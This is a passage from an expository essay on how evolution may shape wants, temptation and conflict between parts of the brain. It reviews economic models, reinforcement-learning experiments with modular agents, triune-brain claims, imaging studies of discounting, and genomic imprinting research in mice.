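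Vromen concludes that Robson explains why reasoning well about one's wants is advantageous but assumes the wants themselves. This is a fair objection on the question of how wants first arose. It is weaker against the sampling example, which doesn't require exceptional memory and concerns only whether an inherited preference would spread once it appeared.

### Wants that correct mistaken beliefs

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, start from beliefs instead. An animal can accept or refuse an option, such as a meal. Its chance of surviving to reproduce is p if it accepts and q if it refuses, but it may misjudge both. It gets 1 unit of utility from success and an additional y from the act of eating, so it eats when

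estimated p + y > estimated q

If the animal interpreted its evidence correctly, the best value of y would be zero. It would eat when eating helped and would need no taste for food. If it makes systematic mistakes, the best y satisfies

E[p − q | estimated p − estimated q = −y] = 0

This means that the animal should be undecided in exactly those cases where eating and refusing really are equally good on average.

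In one of their examples, the chance of success after refusing is always 1/3, but the animal's impression of it is a random number between 0 and 1. The chance after eating is also spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the animal judges it correctly. When the two options look equally good to the animal, eating succeeds 1/2 of the time on average and refusing 1/3, so the animal does better with a want that pushes it towards eating. The best size for that push is y = 1/3. It raises the animal's overall chance of success from 50 percent to 52.5 percent, nearly half of the gain from perfect knowledge, which would raise it to 55.6 percent.

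The strength of a want depends on the mistakes an animal would otherwise make in close decisions, and can be a poor guide to how much the thing wanted matters. Samuelson and Swinkels use this to explain why people fear snakes more than mushrooms. Suppose that one in 1,000 crossings of a snake-infested swamp ends in a fatal bite and the rest are harmless. Someone who wrongly believes the swamp is safe and crosses it daily will probably die within two years, without warning. A poisonous mushroom might kill two people in 1,000 at the first meal, but it makes the rest ill, and they stop eating it. A fear that persists despite evidence of safety is therefore more useful against snakes than against mushrooms.

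### The steak on the table

An animal's judgment may also be more accurate in some situations than in others. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that a hunter has fairly good information about today's hunting, because he can observe changes in the herds and dangers, but worse information about the value of eating. After years of plenty he may think he can skip a meal, although famine could come next year. A strong taste for steak would send him on hunts he rightly considers too dangerous, but a weak one would let him pass up steak he already has.

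A moderate taste for steak, combined with a penalty for leaving a visible steak uneaten, avoids both problems. In one of their numerical examples, eating steak adds 1/8 to utility and refusing a steak that is present subtracts 1/4. The table applies these values to two people who differ in how well off they expect to be without the steak. The last three columns give utility.

| Estimated chance of success if she eats | Estimated chance if she doesn't | No steak present, goes without | Steak present, eats it | Steak present, refuses it |
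|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.525 | 0.35 |
| 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.525 | 0.65 |

The first person wouldn't seek out a steak with these prospects, since 0.525 is less than 0.60, but she would eat one in front of her and then wish it had never been there. The second person would resist the steak, but its presence makes her worse off too, so both have reason to avoid the steakhouse.

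Discounting can't produce this kind of temptation, because it involves no delay. We could test for it by asking whether someone would pay to have a temptation put out of sight when she is certain to resist it. Someone with the preferences in the table would pay, while someone whose only problem is present bias would gain nothing from having it removed.

Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that present bias itself could serve the same purpose. Eating brings pleasure at once and consequences later, so extra weight on the present strengthens the taste for food when food is at hand. Nearly all the rewards of a hunt come later, so the extra weight hardly affects the decision to hunt. This would make present bias an adaptation to poor information. But they only sketch the idea, and it works only if people were worse at judging whether to eat than at judging how to get food.

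Samuelson and Swinkels give an example in which the best design penalizes the animal for accepting the option it knows more about, and neither rewards nor penalizes it for accepting the other. With the right assumptions about what our ancestors knew about their options, the theory could accommodate many different patterns of temptation, and nobody has measured what they knew.

### How useful wants come to disagree

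A want could evolve if it helped people reproduce on average in the conditions that shaped it. A forager who seldom found rich food could satisfy her hunger with it, probably without harming her health. Where rich food is always on sale, the same hunger conflicts with the wish to stay healthy. Similarly, contraception now lets people satisfy their desire for sex without having children.

Wants can also oppose a considered plan. Suppose the best amount of fat was once 10 units but is now 4, and someone learns this from good medical research. If her taste for fat still has the strength that suited her ancestors, who knew very little (λ = 0.9), she will eat 9.4 units, even though her knowledge is far better than their experience was.

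*Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) considers by-products like these as one explanation for bad decisions. But Samuelson and Swinkels argue that changed conditions are only part of the explanation. In their model, the steak tempts people even in the conditions their preferences evolved for, and the discomfort is part of how those preferences work.

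### Several wants on one scale

An animal with many wants can still choose coherently. Suppose a hungry animal sees food beside a predator. It has a 90 percent chance of surviving the night without the food and a 98 percent chance if it gets the food safely. If the predator would kill it 5 percent of the time, going for the food gives it a 93 percent chance of surviving, so it should go. If the predator would kill it 10 percent of the time, that chance falls to 88 percent, below the 90 percent it has without the food, so it should stay away. Hunger and fear are both active in each case, but an animal that weighs them correctly will make the choice that gives it the better chance of surviving.

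In *A general framework for modelling trade‐offs in adaptive behaviour*, Houston, Fromhage and McNamara extend this to any mixture of energy, danger and breeding by converting each into reproductive value. Brains may do something similar. Robson and Robalino cite evidence that pleasures as different as food and music share much of their circuitry. According to *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, selection could also favor agents that consistently maximize a single utility function, because separate rules for every new situation may add too much complexity.

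Whether an animal with several wants acts consistently depends on how it combines them. Suppose it can sleep in any of three places. For food, the best is A, then B, then C. For safety, the order is B, C, A, and for warmth it is C, A, B. If the animal always moved to a place that was better on two of these three counts, it would leave B for A, A for C and C for B, and would never stop moving. If it had the same wants but scored each place for food, safety and warmth and added up the scores, it would stay at the place with the highest total.

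Even the tempted diner is consistent, though her wants conflict. Before she enters the steakhouse, she would rather stay out, but if she has to go in, she would rather eat the steak than refuse it. When the steak arrives, she may feel miserable, but she has not changed her mind. An animal works against its own plans only if the weights on its wants shift as a reward comes near, or if its wants drive its behavior without being weighed on a common scale.

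## Why might the best possible brain contain parts in conflict?

In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) analyzed decision-making systems mathematically and found that, under natural physiological limits, the best system can contain "selfish" agents that conflict with one another, even though the whole system serves a single purpose. The finding challenges the intuition that internal conflict is wasteful and that the best brain would weigh every want on one scale, always choosing the option that does most for reproduction.

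### Choosing with too little tissue

For example, suppose a hungry animal sees food beside a predator, and its brain can distinguish ten levels of hunger and ten levels of danger. A complete list of the right moves would need 100 entries, one for each combination.

Two simple parts can make the same choices. One senses only hunger and pushes the animal towards the food, and the other senses only danger and pushes it away. The animal follows the stronger push. Each part needs one setting for each level of hunger or danger it can sense, so together they need 20 settings.

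To set the pushes, let s be the animal's chance of surviving without the food and x its chance of being killed if it goes. As before, it has a 98 percent chance of surviving if it gets the food safely. Going is better when 0.98 × (1 − x) is greater than s, which is the same as

x < 1 − s/0.98

The danger part should therefore push with strength x and the hunger part with strength 1 − s/0.98. The table gives both as percentages.

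| Chance of surviving without the food | Push towards the food | Push away of 5 | Push away of 10 | Push away of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.2 | Goes | Stays away | Stays away |
| 70% | 28.6 | Goes | Goes | Stays away |
| 50% | 49.0 | Goes | Goes | Goes |

The animal makes the better choice every time, so a larger brain could not improve its choices. If its brain is limited to 20 settings, it cannot hold the full list, and the two opposed parts are as good as any brain it could have.

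The hunger part is selfish in that it acts as if only food mattered. In the first row, it still pushes towards the food when the predator would kill the animal 10 percent of the time, although the animal would be safer staying away. Silencing it in such cases would take an extra connection from the danger sense and would not improve the animal's choices.

The genes in this example don't compete with one another, because a gene that builds the hunger part gets passed on only if the whole animal survives. Livnat and Pippenger conclude more generally that conflict can emerge inside a collective even when natural selection acts only on the collective.

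The saving grows quickly as an animal has more to keep track of. With four needs at ten levels each, a full list of combinations has 10,000 entries, while four separate parts need 40 settings. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* describes the same difficulty for learning, where computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. Speed may matter too. *Selection processes for subagents*, a forum post, suggests that limits on circuit depth (the number of steps a signal can pass through in sequence) could favor several agent-like modules working in parallel.

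Livnat and Pippenger showed that a brain with conflicting parts can be optimal, but not that any real brain has this design. To show that one does, a biologist would have to identify what limits the brain, work out the best design under that limit, and then find that design in brain tissue.

Limited resources can also lead a brain without conflicting parts to make inconsistent choices. Glimcher (2022), in *Efficiently irrational*, attributes such choices to a trade-off between representing values precisely and saving energy. An animal that represents values imprecisely might choose differently on two identical occasions even if it had only one goal.

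### Two advisers and a supervisor

In *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures*, Bisin and Iantchev (2010) give a different reason for a divided brain: it may withstand harmful mutations better. They compare two designs with three modules each. In the unitary design, all the modules connect to each other and jointly produce one response. In the hierarchical design, two advisory modules that aren't directly connected each recommend an action. The third module, a supervisor, makes its own estimate of the right action and carries out whichever recommendation is closer to it.

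Harmful mutations occur at the same rate in both designs, and offspring inherit them. In the unitary design, every mutation worsens the animal's behavior. In the hierarchical design, a single mutation does no harm. If it alters one adviser, the supervisor follows the other, and if it alters the supervisor, both advisers still recommend the right action.

Suppose each module has a 10 percent chance of being faulty. The unitary design works only if all three modules are sound, which happens 73 percent of the time (0.9³). The hierarchical design works whenever at least two are sound, which happens 97 percent of the time.

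In the proof, an animal with the hierarchical design survives and reproduces in a stable environment at least as well as one with the unitary design, whatever its age and mutations, and sometimes better. The hierarchical design therefore has a higher long-run growth factor, the λ of the Euler-Lotka equation. Bisin and Iantchev show that this holds even if both designs use the same amount of energy.

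The proof depends mainly on the assumption that every mutation harms the unitary design. In the example above, a single module on its own would work 90 percent of the time, which is better than three connected ones. The unitary design does badly because it has three modules that can fail and no spare, while the hierarchical design has a spare adviser. If a densely connected network also had spare capacity, so that some mutations left its behavior unchanged, the proof would no longer apply.

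Bisin and Iantchev support their model with evidence that some inherited conditions change connections only in certain regions of the brain. One is synesthesia, in which people may see letters as inherently colored. This evidence makes it plausible that a mutation could damage only part of the brain, but it doesn't show that every mutation would harm a densely connected brain.

The hierarchical design can also grow more slowly than the unitary one when the environment fluctuates. Bisin and Iantchev assume that the unitary design responds more precisely to small changes but uses more energy, because it sends more signals between its modules. They cite an estimate that signalling accounts for over three-quarters of the brain's energy use. With both effects in the model, the hierarchical design grows faster if its precision is above a critical level, but more slowly if it is very imprecise.

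### Does the disagreement itself help?

In this model, the brain's hierarchical structure can be useful even when the conflict between its modules is merely harmless. In Bisin and Iantchev's numerical example of a stable environment, 63 percent of the population end up with modules that disagree about what to do, yet practically everyone takes the right action. Selection doesn't remove mutations that do no harm, so they build up.

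Bisin and Iantchev argue that in a fluctuating environment, conflict between modules protects a population against changes it can't detect. If everyone's modules agreed on the best action for present conditions, a change would leave everyone taking an action suited to the old ones. In their second example, the environment switches between two states every generation. The share of the population with conflicting modules rises to 78 percent, and between 45 and 90 percent take an action that doesn't suit the current state.

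But in this example, diversity has hardly any advantage. The best action yields 1.03 offspring, the worst 0.9892, and an intermediate action 1.0094 in either state. Over two generations, one in each state, a family line that always takes the action suited to one state grows by a factor of 1.03 × 0.9892, or about 1.019. A line that always takes the intermediate action grows by 1.0094 × 1.0094, also about 1.019. Selection therefore barely favors one line over the other, and mutation can mix them freely.

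Even a line that split its offspring evenly between the two extreme actions in every generation would grow only 0.02 percent faster per generation. Diversity would give a larger advantage if the wrong action reduced the number of offspring by much more than 4 percent, but this example shows only that conflict can exist with almost no loss of growth.

Bisin and Iantchev also connect their design to Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin's 1981 model of self-control, in which a farsighted planner tries to restrain a short-sighted doer. Suppose someone has 100 units to spend over two periods. One adviser recommends spending 60 now, the other recommends 80, and the supervisor prefers 50. The person spends 60. If the advisers recommended 80 and 90, the person would spend 80, even though the supervisor still preferred 50.

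This describes acting against one's better judgment, but it doesn't explain why people so often favour the present too much. A random fault could just as easily produce an adviser who saves too much. To explain present bias with this design, we need a separate reason for at least one adviser to be short-sighted.

### One learner or four

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared a unified agent with a divided one in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*. Both were programs that learned by reinforcement, trying actions and adjusting to the rewards that followed.

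Each agent lived on a grid with four resources, concentrated in different places. It could see only its own square and the eight around it. It had four internal levels, comparable to the body's water or sugar, and each rose when the agent stood where the matching resource was plentiful. All four levels started at 0.5, had a target of 5, and fell by 0.004 at every step, so a level at its target would drop to zero in 1,250 steps if not refilled. The agent had one life of 30,000 steps to learn in.

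The unified agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much future reward each possible action will bring. Its reward combined all four needs into one number. The divided agent had four such networks, each rewarded for one need only. It added the four networks' estimates for each direction and moved in the direction with the highest total.

Dulberg and colleagues took some care to make the comparison fair. Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters. The researchers also searched for the discount factor that worked best for the unified agent and used it for both agents. That factor was 0.5 per step, so a reward ten steps away counted for only 0.1 percent as much as an immediate one. They measured success by the average distance from the targets over the second half of the agent's life, with no discounting.

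The two agents differed mainly in how much they needed to explore. Learning programs usually start by moving at random, so that they don't settle too early on a poor habit. Here, the share of random moves fell from 100 percent to 1 percent over a period that the researchers varied from one step to 10,000. The unified agent did better with longer periods. With a period of just one step, the divided agent did at least as well as the best unified agents did with any period. It also reached its target levels sooner, while the unified agent overshot at first.

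Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each learner explores when the other learners determine what the agent does. Suppose the food learner values going left at 3 and right at 1, while the water learner values left at 0 and right at 4. The total is 3 for left and 5 for right, so the agent goes right, and the food learner finds out what is there even though it would have chosen left. Once the agent has enough water, the pull toward the right weakens, so the agent goes left and the water learner finds out what is there. They offer this as a hypothesis and didn't test it separately.

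One way to test this would be to build a third agent from four networks that all receive the same combined reward. If it explored just as well, the advantage would come from having several learners, whatever their goals. If it didn't, we would have better evidence that separate needs matter.

### The unified agent's handicap

Dulberg and colleagues also tested how the agents coped with a shock. Halfway through, they fixed one internal level at 20, far above anything the agents had experienced before. The divided agent kept its other three levels steady, but the unified agent's other levels were disturbed and did not clearly recover.

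The reward formula may explain much of this. The unified agent's reward at each step was the fall in its overall drive, which combined the distances from the four targets:

drive = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

Here d₁ to d₄ are the distances. For a learner with a single need, the formula reduces to d². The table compares the reward each agent gets for reducing one distance from 1 to 0, depending on how far a second level is from its target. The other two levels are at their targets.

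| Distance of the other level | Reward to the unified agent | Reward to the separate learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0.002 | 1.00 |

A level fixed at 20 stays 15 units from its target whatever the agent does. Under this formula, the unified agent's reward for the same improvement in another level then falls to about 1/450 of its earlier value, while a separate learner's reward doesn't change. The shock therefore removed most of the unified agent's incentive to look after its other needs, and the agent might have coped much better with a different formula.

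The obvious alternative is to reward a unified agent for reducing the sum of the four squared distances, which is what the four learners' rewards add up to. The two agents would then have the same overall goal and differ only in how they learned. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the divided agent's advantage comes from being divided, in this test or in the one on exploration.

Each separate network in this experiment received the same information as the unified agent, including all four internal levels. So the common argument that separate learners can save effort by attending only to what matters for their own need also doesn't apply here. The networks could have learned to ignore irrelevant information, but they had just as much to sort through.

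Dulberg and colleagues expected the advantages of a divided design to grow in more complex environments. In 2023 they published a longer study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds*. A 2025 review, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, summarizes that study's results as suggesting that the divided design is more efficient in such environments.

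### What selfish learners can cost

Separate learners can also cause an agent to make poor choices. In standard Q-learning, each network estimates the value of a move as if it will choose every later move itself. That assumption is false when the network shares control of a body with three others.

Suppose the agent can go to a place with 6 units of food and 6 of water, or to a fork from which it can reach either 10 units of food or 10 of water. Ignoring discounting, the food learner and the water learner each value the fork at 10, because each assumes the agent will go on to its own resource. The two learners' values add up to 20 for the fork and 12 for the other place, so the agent goes to the fork. It then gets 10 units of either food or water, when it could have had 12 units in total.

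A unified learner that had learned the true values would go to the place with both. Larger groups can have the same problem. *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* describes a model of a social network in which conflicting interests generally prevent simple, self-interested agents from finding the arrangement with the highest total benefit. Conflict between parts is therefore worth having only if a unified brain would be worse, for example because it would need too many resources, be too fragile or learn too slowly.

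### Conflict or division of labor?

A skeptic could say that none of this is really conflict. The hunger and danger parts in the first example carry out a subtraction. We can say that the hunger part wants food or that the brain compares two numbers and acts on the difference, and both descriptions predict the same behavior. Mysore and Kothari, in *Mechanisms of competitive selection*, use the second kind of description, in which the brain turns competing sensory inputs and internal states into a single choice.

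Game theory can be a useful way to model the brain, but it can't show whether brain regions have conflicting goals, because it applies equally well to things with no goals. *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* models brain regions as players that each try to influence the others as much as possible, and notes that game theory is well established in fields where the players lack agency.

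The objection is strong against the first example, where each part has one fixed response to each level it senses, but weaker against Dulberg and colleagues' agent. If someone moved the food, the food learner would gradually come to favor a different route, because its reward depends on food alone. To predict what it will do in a new setting, we need to know what it is learning to obtain. Bisin and Iantchev's advisers are closer to the first example, since they only hold recommendations and cannot find new ways to reach a goal.

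A brain can also divide its work without any conflict. One part might judge distance while another judges time, and the animal needs both answers. Parts can also disagree while sharing a goal, as two doctors might about the best treatment for a patient. Edge's *Ceaseless Reinvention Leads To Overlapping Solutions* calls the brain "a machine built of conflicting parts", but compares it to a democracy whose parties all think they know how to solve the same problem, which is a disagreement about means.

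We can separate the two cases by asking whether the parts would still disagree if they all had the same information. Two doctors who see the same test results should come closer to agreeing. The four learners had the same information all along and still favored different moves, because each was rewarded for meeting a different need, so by this standard their conflict was real. Livnat and Pippenger's claim is interesting because it also concerns real conflict, between parts that are selfish agents and not just specialists.

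The test is harder to apply to a living brain. In a 2023 study reported by The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, mice that were both hungry and thirsty switched back and forth between food and water. Switching meets both needs over time and keeps the animals from getting stuck. Activity throughout the brain predicted a mouse's choice before the options appeared. Rival hunger and thirst systems could produce this pattern if one was already dominant, but so could a single system that changes its priorities from time to time.

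### How patient and impatient parts could cause reversals

Opposed parts could explain preference reversals if they differed in patience. Suppose a brain adds up the values from two parts, weighting them equally. One part discounts by 50 percent a day and the other by 1 percent a day. Because each discounts at a constant rate, the impatient part always prefers 10 units to 15 units ten days later, and the patient part always prefers the 15.

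| Days until the smaller reward | Combined value of 10 units | Combined value of 15 units |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| 0 | 10.0 | 6.8 |

The whole brain reverses its preference even though each part is consistent. At 30 days, both rewards are worth almost nothing to the impatient part, so the patient part determines the choice. When the 10 units are available immediately, the impatient part values them fully and outweighs the patient part. Kane and colleagues found that a formula of this form, with one fast and one slow discount rate, best fitted the behavior of the rats in their experiments.

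However, the models of divided brains don't explain why one part would be more impatient than another. Dulberg and colleagues gave all four learners the same discount factor, and the mutations in Bisin and Iantchev's model have no built-in tendency towards impatience. A shortage of tissue might favor separate parts for hunger and fear, but that alone wouldn't give one part a shorter time horizon than the other.

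## Does inner conflict come from the brain's history or from rival genes?

A popular explanation for why one part of the brain would be more impatient than another is that the impatient part is older. Animals had urges to eat, mate and flee long before any of them could plan, and planning may not have replaced those urges. Some biologists have proposed that conflict also arises because the genes a person inherits from her mother push her behavior in a different direction from those she inherits from her father. In both explanations, conflict is a disadvantage that selection has failed to remove, whereas Livnat and Pippenger argued that even the best possible brain could contain conflict.

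### Three brains in one head

The neuroscientist Paul MacLean proposed the best-known version of the historical explanation. He held that the human forebrain combines three formations, which reflect our ancestry among reptiles, early mammals and recent mammals. *Art therapy and neuroscience* describes what he put in each:

| Formation | Main structures | What MacLean thought it did |
|---|---|---|
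| Reptilian | Basal ganglia, parts of the midbrain and diencephalon | Instinct and routine |
| Early mammalian | Limbic system | Maternal care, vocal communication, play |
| Recent mammalian | Neocortex and thalamus | Perception, thought, language |

*The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* quotes MacLean comparing the brain's three formations to connected computers that differed in intelligence, memory and even their "sense of time and space". If the oldest formation discounted the future steeply and the newest hardly at all, people would make patient plans and abandon them as a reward came near.

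Carl Sagan popularized the idea of the triune brain in *The Dragons of Eden* (1977), but evolutionary neuroscientists soon showed that it was wrong, as Quanta Magazine recounts in *Gene expression in neurons solves a brain evolution puzzle* (2023). Psychologists kept teaching it. In 2020, Joseph Cesario, David Johnson and Heather Eisthen criticized it again in "Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside", which Salon reported in *No, you don't have a "lizard brain"* (2020).

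Contrary to what MacLean's scheme implies, reptiles have counterparts of our limbic and neocortical regions, though these differ from ours in size and proportion. The basal ganglia are also much older than reptiles, since the earliest jawed fish had them, according to Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain*.

The supposedly old parts of the brain have kept evolving, too. *Comparative analysis of four nuclei in the human brainstem* reports clusters of cells in the human brainstem that other species don't seem to have. The supposedly new parts came from older ones. According to Quanta Magazine, the best-supported view is that new regions arose mostly when existing circuits duplicated and then changed. Columbia University's *Not So Different, You and I* (2026) similarly reports that the mammalian cortex seems to consist of ancient cell types with altered genetic programs.

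Mammals do retain some old brain structure. Researchers at Brown University compared the part of the mouse cortex that processes smell with the cortex of salamanders, lizards and turtles, and found close similarities, even in individual cell types. One of them, Alexander Fleischmann, concluded that there is "a piece of lizard brain in the mammalian brain" (Carney Institute for Brain Science, *The reptile brain is real*, 2025). But this piece processes smell, so its survival doesn't show that mammals also kept a reptile's impatience.

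### What history can still explain

The defensible version of the historical explanation is that selection modified old circuits instead of adding new ones on top, but each modification had to work in the brain that existed at the time. *Five Breakthroughs* reconstructs the evolution of the human brain as a series of such changes, each dependent on earlier ones. Selection can then fail to reach a better design if every route to it passes through worse ones.

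Suppose an ancestor had separate circuits for urges and plans, and merging them required two genetic changes, either of which would lower reproduction by 5 percent on its own. Each change occurs in one in a million births, and each generation has 10,000 births. Selection keeps removing individuals with only one change, so on average each change is present in about 1 in 50,000 individuals. If we ignore the reshuffling of genes through sex, an individual with both changes would appear about once in 2.5 million generations. By contrast, a single change that raised reproduction by 1 percent would occur about once in 100 generations and have a 2 percent chance of spreading, so the average wait for one that spreads would be about 5,000 generations.

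The brain's evolutionary history plausibly explains why it has separate circuits, if joining them would take several changes at once. It explains less convincingly why one of those circuits is so impatient, because selection could seemingly make a circuit more patient, or weaken its influence, in small steps. The historical explanation needs evidence that such steps were unavailable or harmful, and the comparative anatomy provides none.

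Green and colleagues' pigeons reversed their preferences as food came near, even though pigeons have no neocortex of the mammalian kind. This is another difficulty for the idea that reversals come from a clash between old urges and the neocortex.

### Is there a separate system for immediate rewards?

If an impatient system and a patient one compete over every tempting choice, brain scans might reveal them. In 2004 Samuel McClure and colleagues published the first brain-imaging study of choices between rewards at different times, and inferred that people use separate systems for immediate and delayed rewards. According to *Delay discounting without decision-making*, the medial prefrontal cortex (behind the middle of the forehead) and the striatum (part of the basal ganglia) were active mainly when a choice included an immediate reward. Their activity didn't differ between rewards due in two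 weeks and in a month. This pattern resembles the beta-delta formula, in which immediate rewards are also a special case.

Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher reached a different conclusion in 2007. They scanned people's brains as they chose between sums of money available at different times, and found a single system whose activity tracked subjective value, which is what a reward is worth to a person after discounting for delay. The study had only 10 participants, according to *Neural Correlates of Time Versus Money in Product Evaluation*.

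The two hypotheses are hard to separate because an immediate reward usually has a high subjective value. For a hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.1 per day, a reward delayed by two weeks keeps 42 percent of its value, and one delayed by a month keeps 25 percent. A brain region that tracked value alone would respond far more strongly to an immediate reward than to either delayed one, and the difference between its responses to the delayed ones might be too small to detect.

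*Delay discounting without decision-making* used a wider gap, comparing immediate rewards with rewards due in 10 and 100 days. Under the hyperbolic formula with k = 0.01, these are worth 100, 91 and 50 percent of the full amount. Whenever k is below 0.08, a reward loses more value between day 10 and day 100 than in the first 10 days. Activity in a region that tracked value should therefore usually have differed more between the two delays than between now and day 10. Neither the medial prefrontal cortex nor the striatum responded differently to the two delays. This favors McClure and colleagues, but the participants were classifying rewards instead of choosing between them, and may have ignored the length of the longer delays.

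Other results favor a shared value system. *Charting the brain networks of impulsivity* pooled many experiments and found that the regions active when people chose the smaller, sooner reward largely overlapped with those that track subjective value. No region was consistently more active when people chose the larger, later reward, so the analysis found no sign of a separate system for patient choices.

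*Pubertal testosterone correlates with adolescent impatience and dorsal striatal activity* found that the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, was more active when adolescents chose the later reward. We would expect the opposite if it belonged to a system that pushed them towards immediate rewards. The study suggests that these adolescents, who usually took the sooner reward, waited only when they especially valued the later one.

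*How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes* finds that researchers still disagree about what each brain region contributes to such choices. They have also moved away from models in which just two systems compete. *The date/delay effect in intertemporal choice* summarizes a model with five systems, one each for perception, memory, subjective value, comparison and movement. *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification* suggests that a region outside the value system helps people wait by keeping their minds on future outcomes, and tests whether it does this by altering the value signal.

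Even a single value signal wouldn't rule out a divided brain. If a patient part and an impatient part each valued a reward and another region added up the results, a scan of that region would show one signal. A better test would hold subjective value constant. Someone with k = 0.1 per day values 10 units now and 20 units in ten days equally. A region that tracks value should therefore respond equally to both, while a system for immediate rewards should respond only to the first.

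Neither outcome would show how old the systems are. The value regions in these studies include the striatum, which MacLean assigned to the reptilian formation, his oldest layer, and the prefrontal cortex, which he assigned to the newest. Both were active when people chose impatiently, so impatience isn't confined to the oldest layer.

### Half-siblings and divided interests

The evolutionary biologist David Haig started from the observation that some choices take effort, which would not be true of a computer built to maximize reproduction. Haig allowed that some inner conflict may be only apparent and that some may reflect limits on what selection can perfect. But he suggested that some of it is real, because different contributors to a decision serve different genetic ends. The philosopher David Spurrett examines this argument in *Does Intragenomic conflict predict Intrapersonal Conflict?*

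Haig's example is a boy called Bob, who has a half-sister, Maddy, with the same mother and a different father. Bob can give Maddy a benefit B at a cost C to himself. Whether this spreads a gene of Bob's depends on the chance that Maddy carries a copy of it:

| Where Bob's gene came from | Chance that Maddy has a copy | Helping spreads the gene if |
|---|---|---|
| His mother | 1/2 | B is more than 2C |
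| His father | 0 | Never |
| Either parent, with no record of which | 1/4 | B is more than 4C |

If Bob loses 1 unit by helping Maddy and she gains 3, his help spreads the genes he got from his mother but reduces the spread of those he got from his father. "Interests" is shorthand for this difference in which action would leave more copies of each set of genes.

Most genes have the same effect whichever parent they come from, so selection can only fit them to the average in the last row. Imprinted genes are an exception. A chemical mark from the egg or sperm makes the body use them more, or only, when they come from one particular parent. *The contribution of imprinted genes to neurodevelopmental and neuropsychiatric disorders* reports about 200 well-established imprinted sites, while Kotler and Haig (2018), in *The tempo of human childhood*, count more than 315 imprinted genes in humans.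 Silencing a working copy leaves no backup if the other is faulty, so some benefit must have made up for that risk.

Growth in the womb provides the clearest evidence that conflict was the reason. A father's genes in a fetus gain from taking more of the mother's resources, because her future children may have other fathers. In mice, the gene Igf2 promotes growth and is active when it comes from the father. Another gene, Igf2r, is active when it comes from the mother and breaks down the growth factor Igf2 produces. When both are active, their effects largely cancel out.

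This is a wasteful way to reach a normal body size. *Brinkmanship in intragenomic conflict* compares such escalation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would do better if both held back.

### Weak suckling and broken sleep

Two human disorders involving the same group of genes on chromosome 15 show that imprinted genes also affect behavior. In Prader-Willi syndrome, a child lacks the working copies that normally come from the father, either because that stretch of the father's chromosome is missing or because both copies of the chromosome came from the mother. In Angelman syndrome, the copies that normally come from the mother don't work.

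Infants with Prader-Willi syndrome suckle weakly and sleep a lot, while infants with Angelman syndrome wake often. Kotler and Haig argue that the father's genes normally promote strong suckling and waking at night. Breastfeeding suppresses the mother's fertility, so a demanding baby delays the birth of a competing sibling. Because that sibling may have a different father, the delay benefits the baby's paternal genes more than its maternal ones.

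The feeding behavior of older children is harder to explain. After weaning, children with Prader-Willi syndrome develop an enormous appetite, although they lack the genes that supposedly make children demanding. Haig and others first linked the change to the end of breastfeeding. Kotler and Haig now link it to a longer human weaning in two stages, first from milk to specially prepared food and then to an adult diet. On their account, a child who forages for herself needs less from her mother. This may be right, but they revised the explanation to fit a pattern they already knew.

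*Evolution of Genomic Imprinting with Biparental Care* (Úbeda, 2008) also shows that the predicted pattern can reverse when fathers provide some of the care, which makes the theory harder to test unless researchers know how much care ancestral fathers gave. The disorders also cause cognitive impairments, so some symptoms may reflect general damage to development. Either way, the symptoms concern what a baby takes from its mother and don't show an adult torn between a reward now and a reward later.

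### Mice that wait

The most direct evidence about waiting comes from mice. In *Impulsive Choice in Mice Lacking Paternal Expression of Grb10 Suggests Intragenomic Conflict* (2018), Dent, Humby and colleagues studied Grb10, a gene that is active in the brain only when inherited from the father. They offered male mice 25 microlitres of diluted condensed milk after 1 second or 50 microlitres after 1, 8 or 16 seconds. Mice without a working paternal copy chose the larger reward more often than their normal littermates. In an earlier experiment with the same task, mice lacking the maternal copy of another gene, Nesp, chose it less often. In normal mice, the father's copy of Grb10 seems to make choosing the sooner reward more likely, while the mother's copy of Nesp seems to make choosing the later one more likely.

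One weakness of the Grb10 result is that the two groups already differed when both rewards came after 1 second, and the gap did not grow significantly with the delay. Dent and colleagues suggest that normal mice may have come to avoid the hole they associated with long waits. When both rewards had equal delays throughout a session, the groups made the same choices, so waiting did affect their choices in some way.

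The same mice may be bold rather than patient. Waiting is risky in the wild, because a competitor could take a delayed reward or a predator could arrive first. In *Mice lacking paternal expression of imprinted Grb10 are risk-takers* (2020), Dent, Rienecker and colleagues trained mice to cross a chamber for food and then added the smell of a fox. Mice without the paternal copy set off an average of 85 seconds sooner than normal mice. They startled as strongly as normal mice after smelling the fox and worked no harder for food, so neither weaker fear nor greater hunger seems to explain the difference.

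This fits a theory that doesn't depend on half-siblings. In most mammals, males differ more than females in how many offspring they have. According to the theory, this makes selection favor caution more strongly in genes that come from fathers, even if that somewhat lowers average reproduction. Dent and colleagues also consider a kinship explanation. If males leave home and females stay, a neighbor who takes the food is more likely to share the loser's maternal genes, which makes a lost gamble less harmful to those genes. They propose comparing species, because the kinship explanation predicts that the effects will vary with which sex leaves home, whereas the first theory predicts much the same pattern in nearly all mammals.

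There is no comparable evidence in people. Dent and colleagues report that a genetic study of discounting in 23,217 adults found no link to either gene. The study also failed to detect dopamine genes with known roles in impulsive behavior, so the absence of a link is only weak evidence against an effect.

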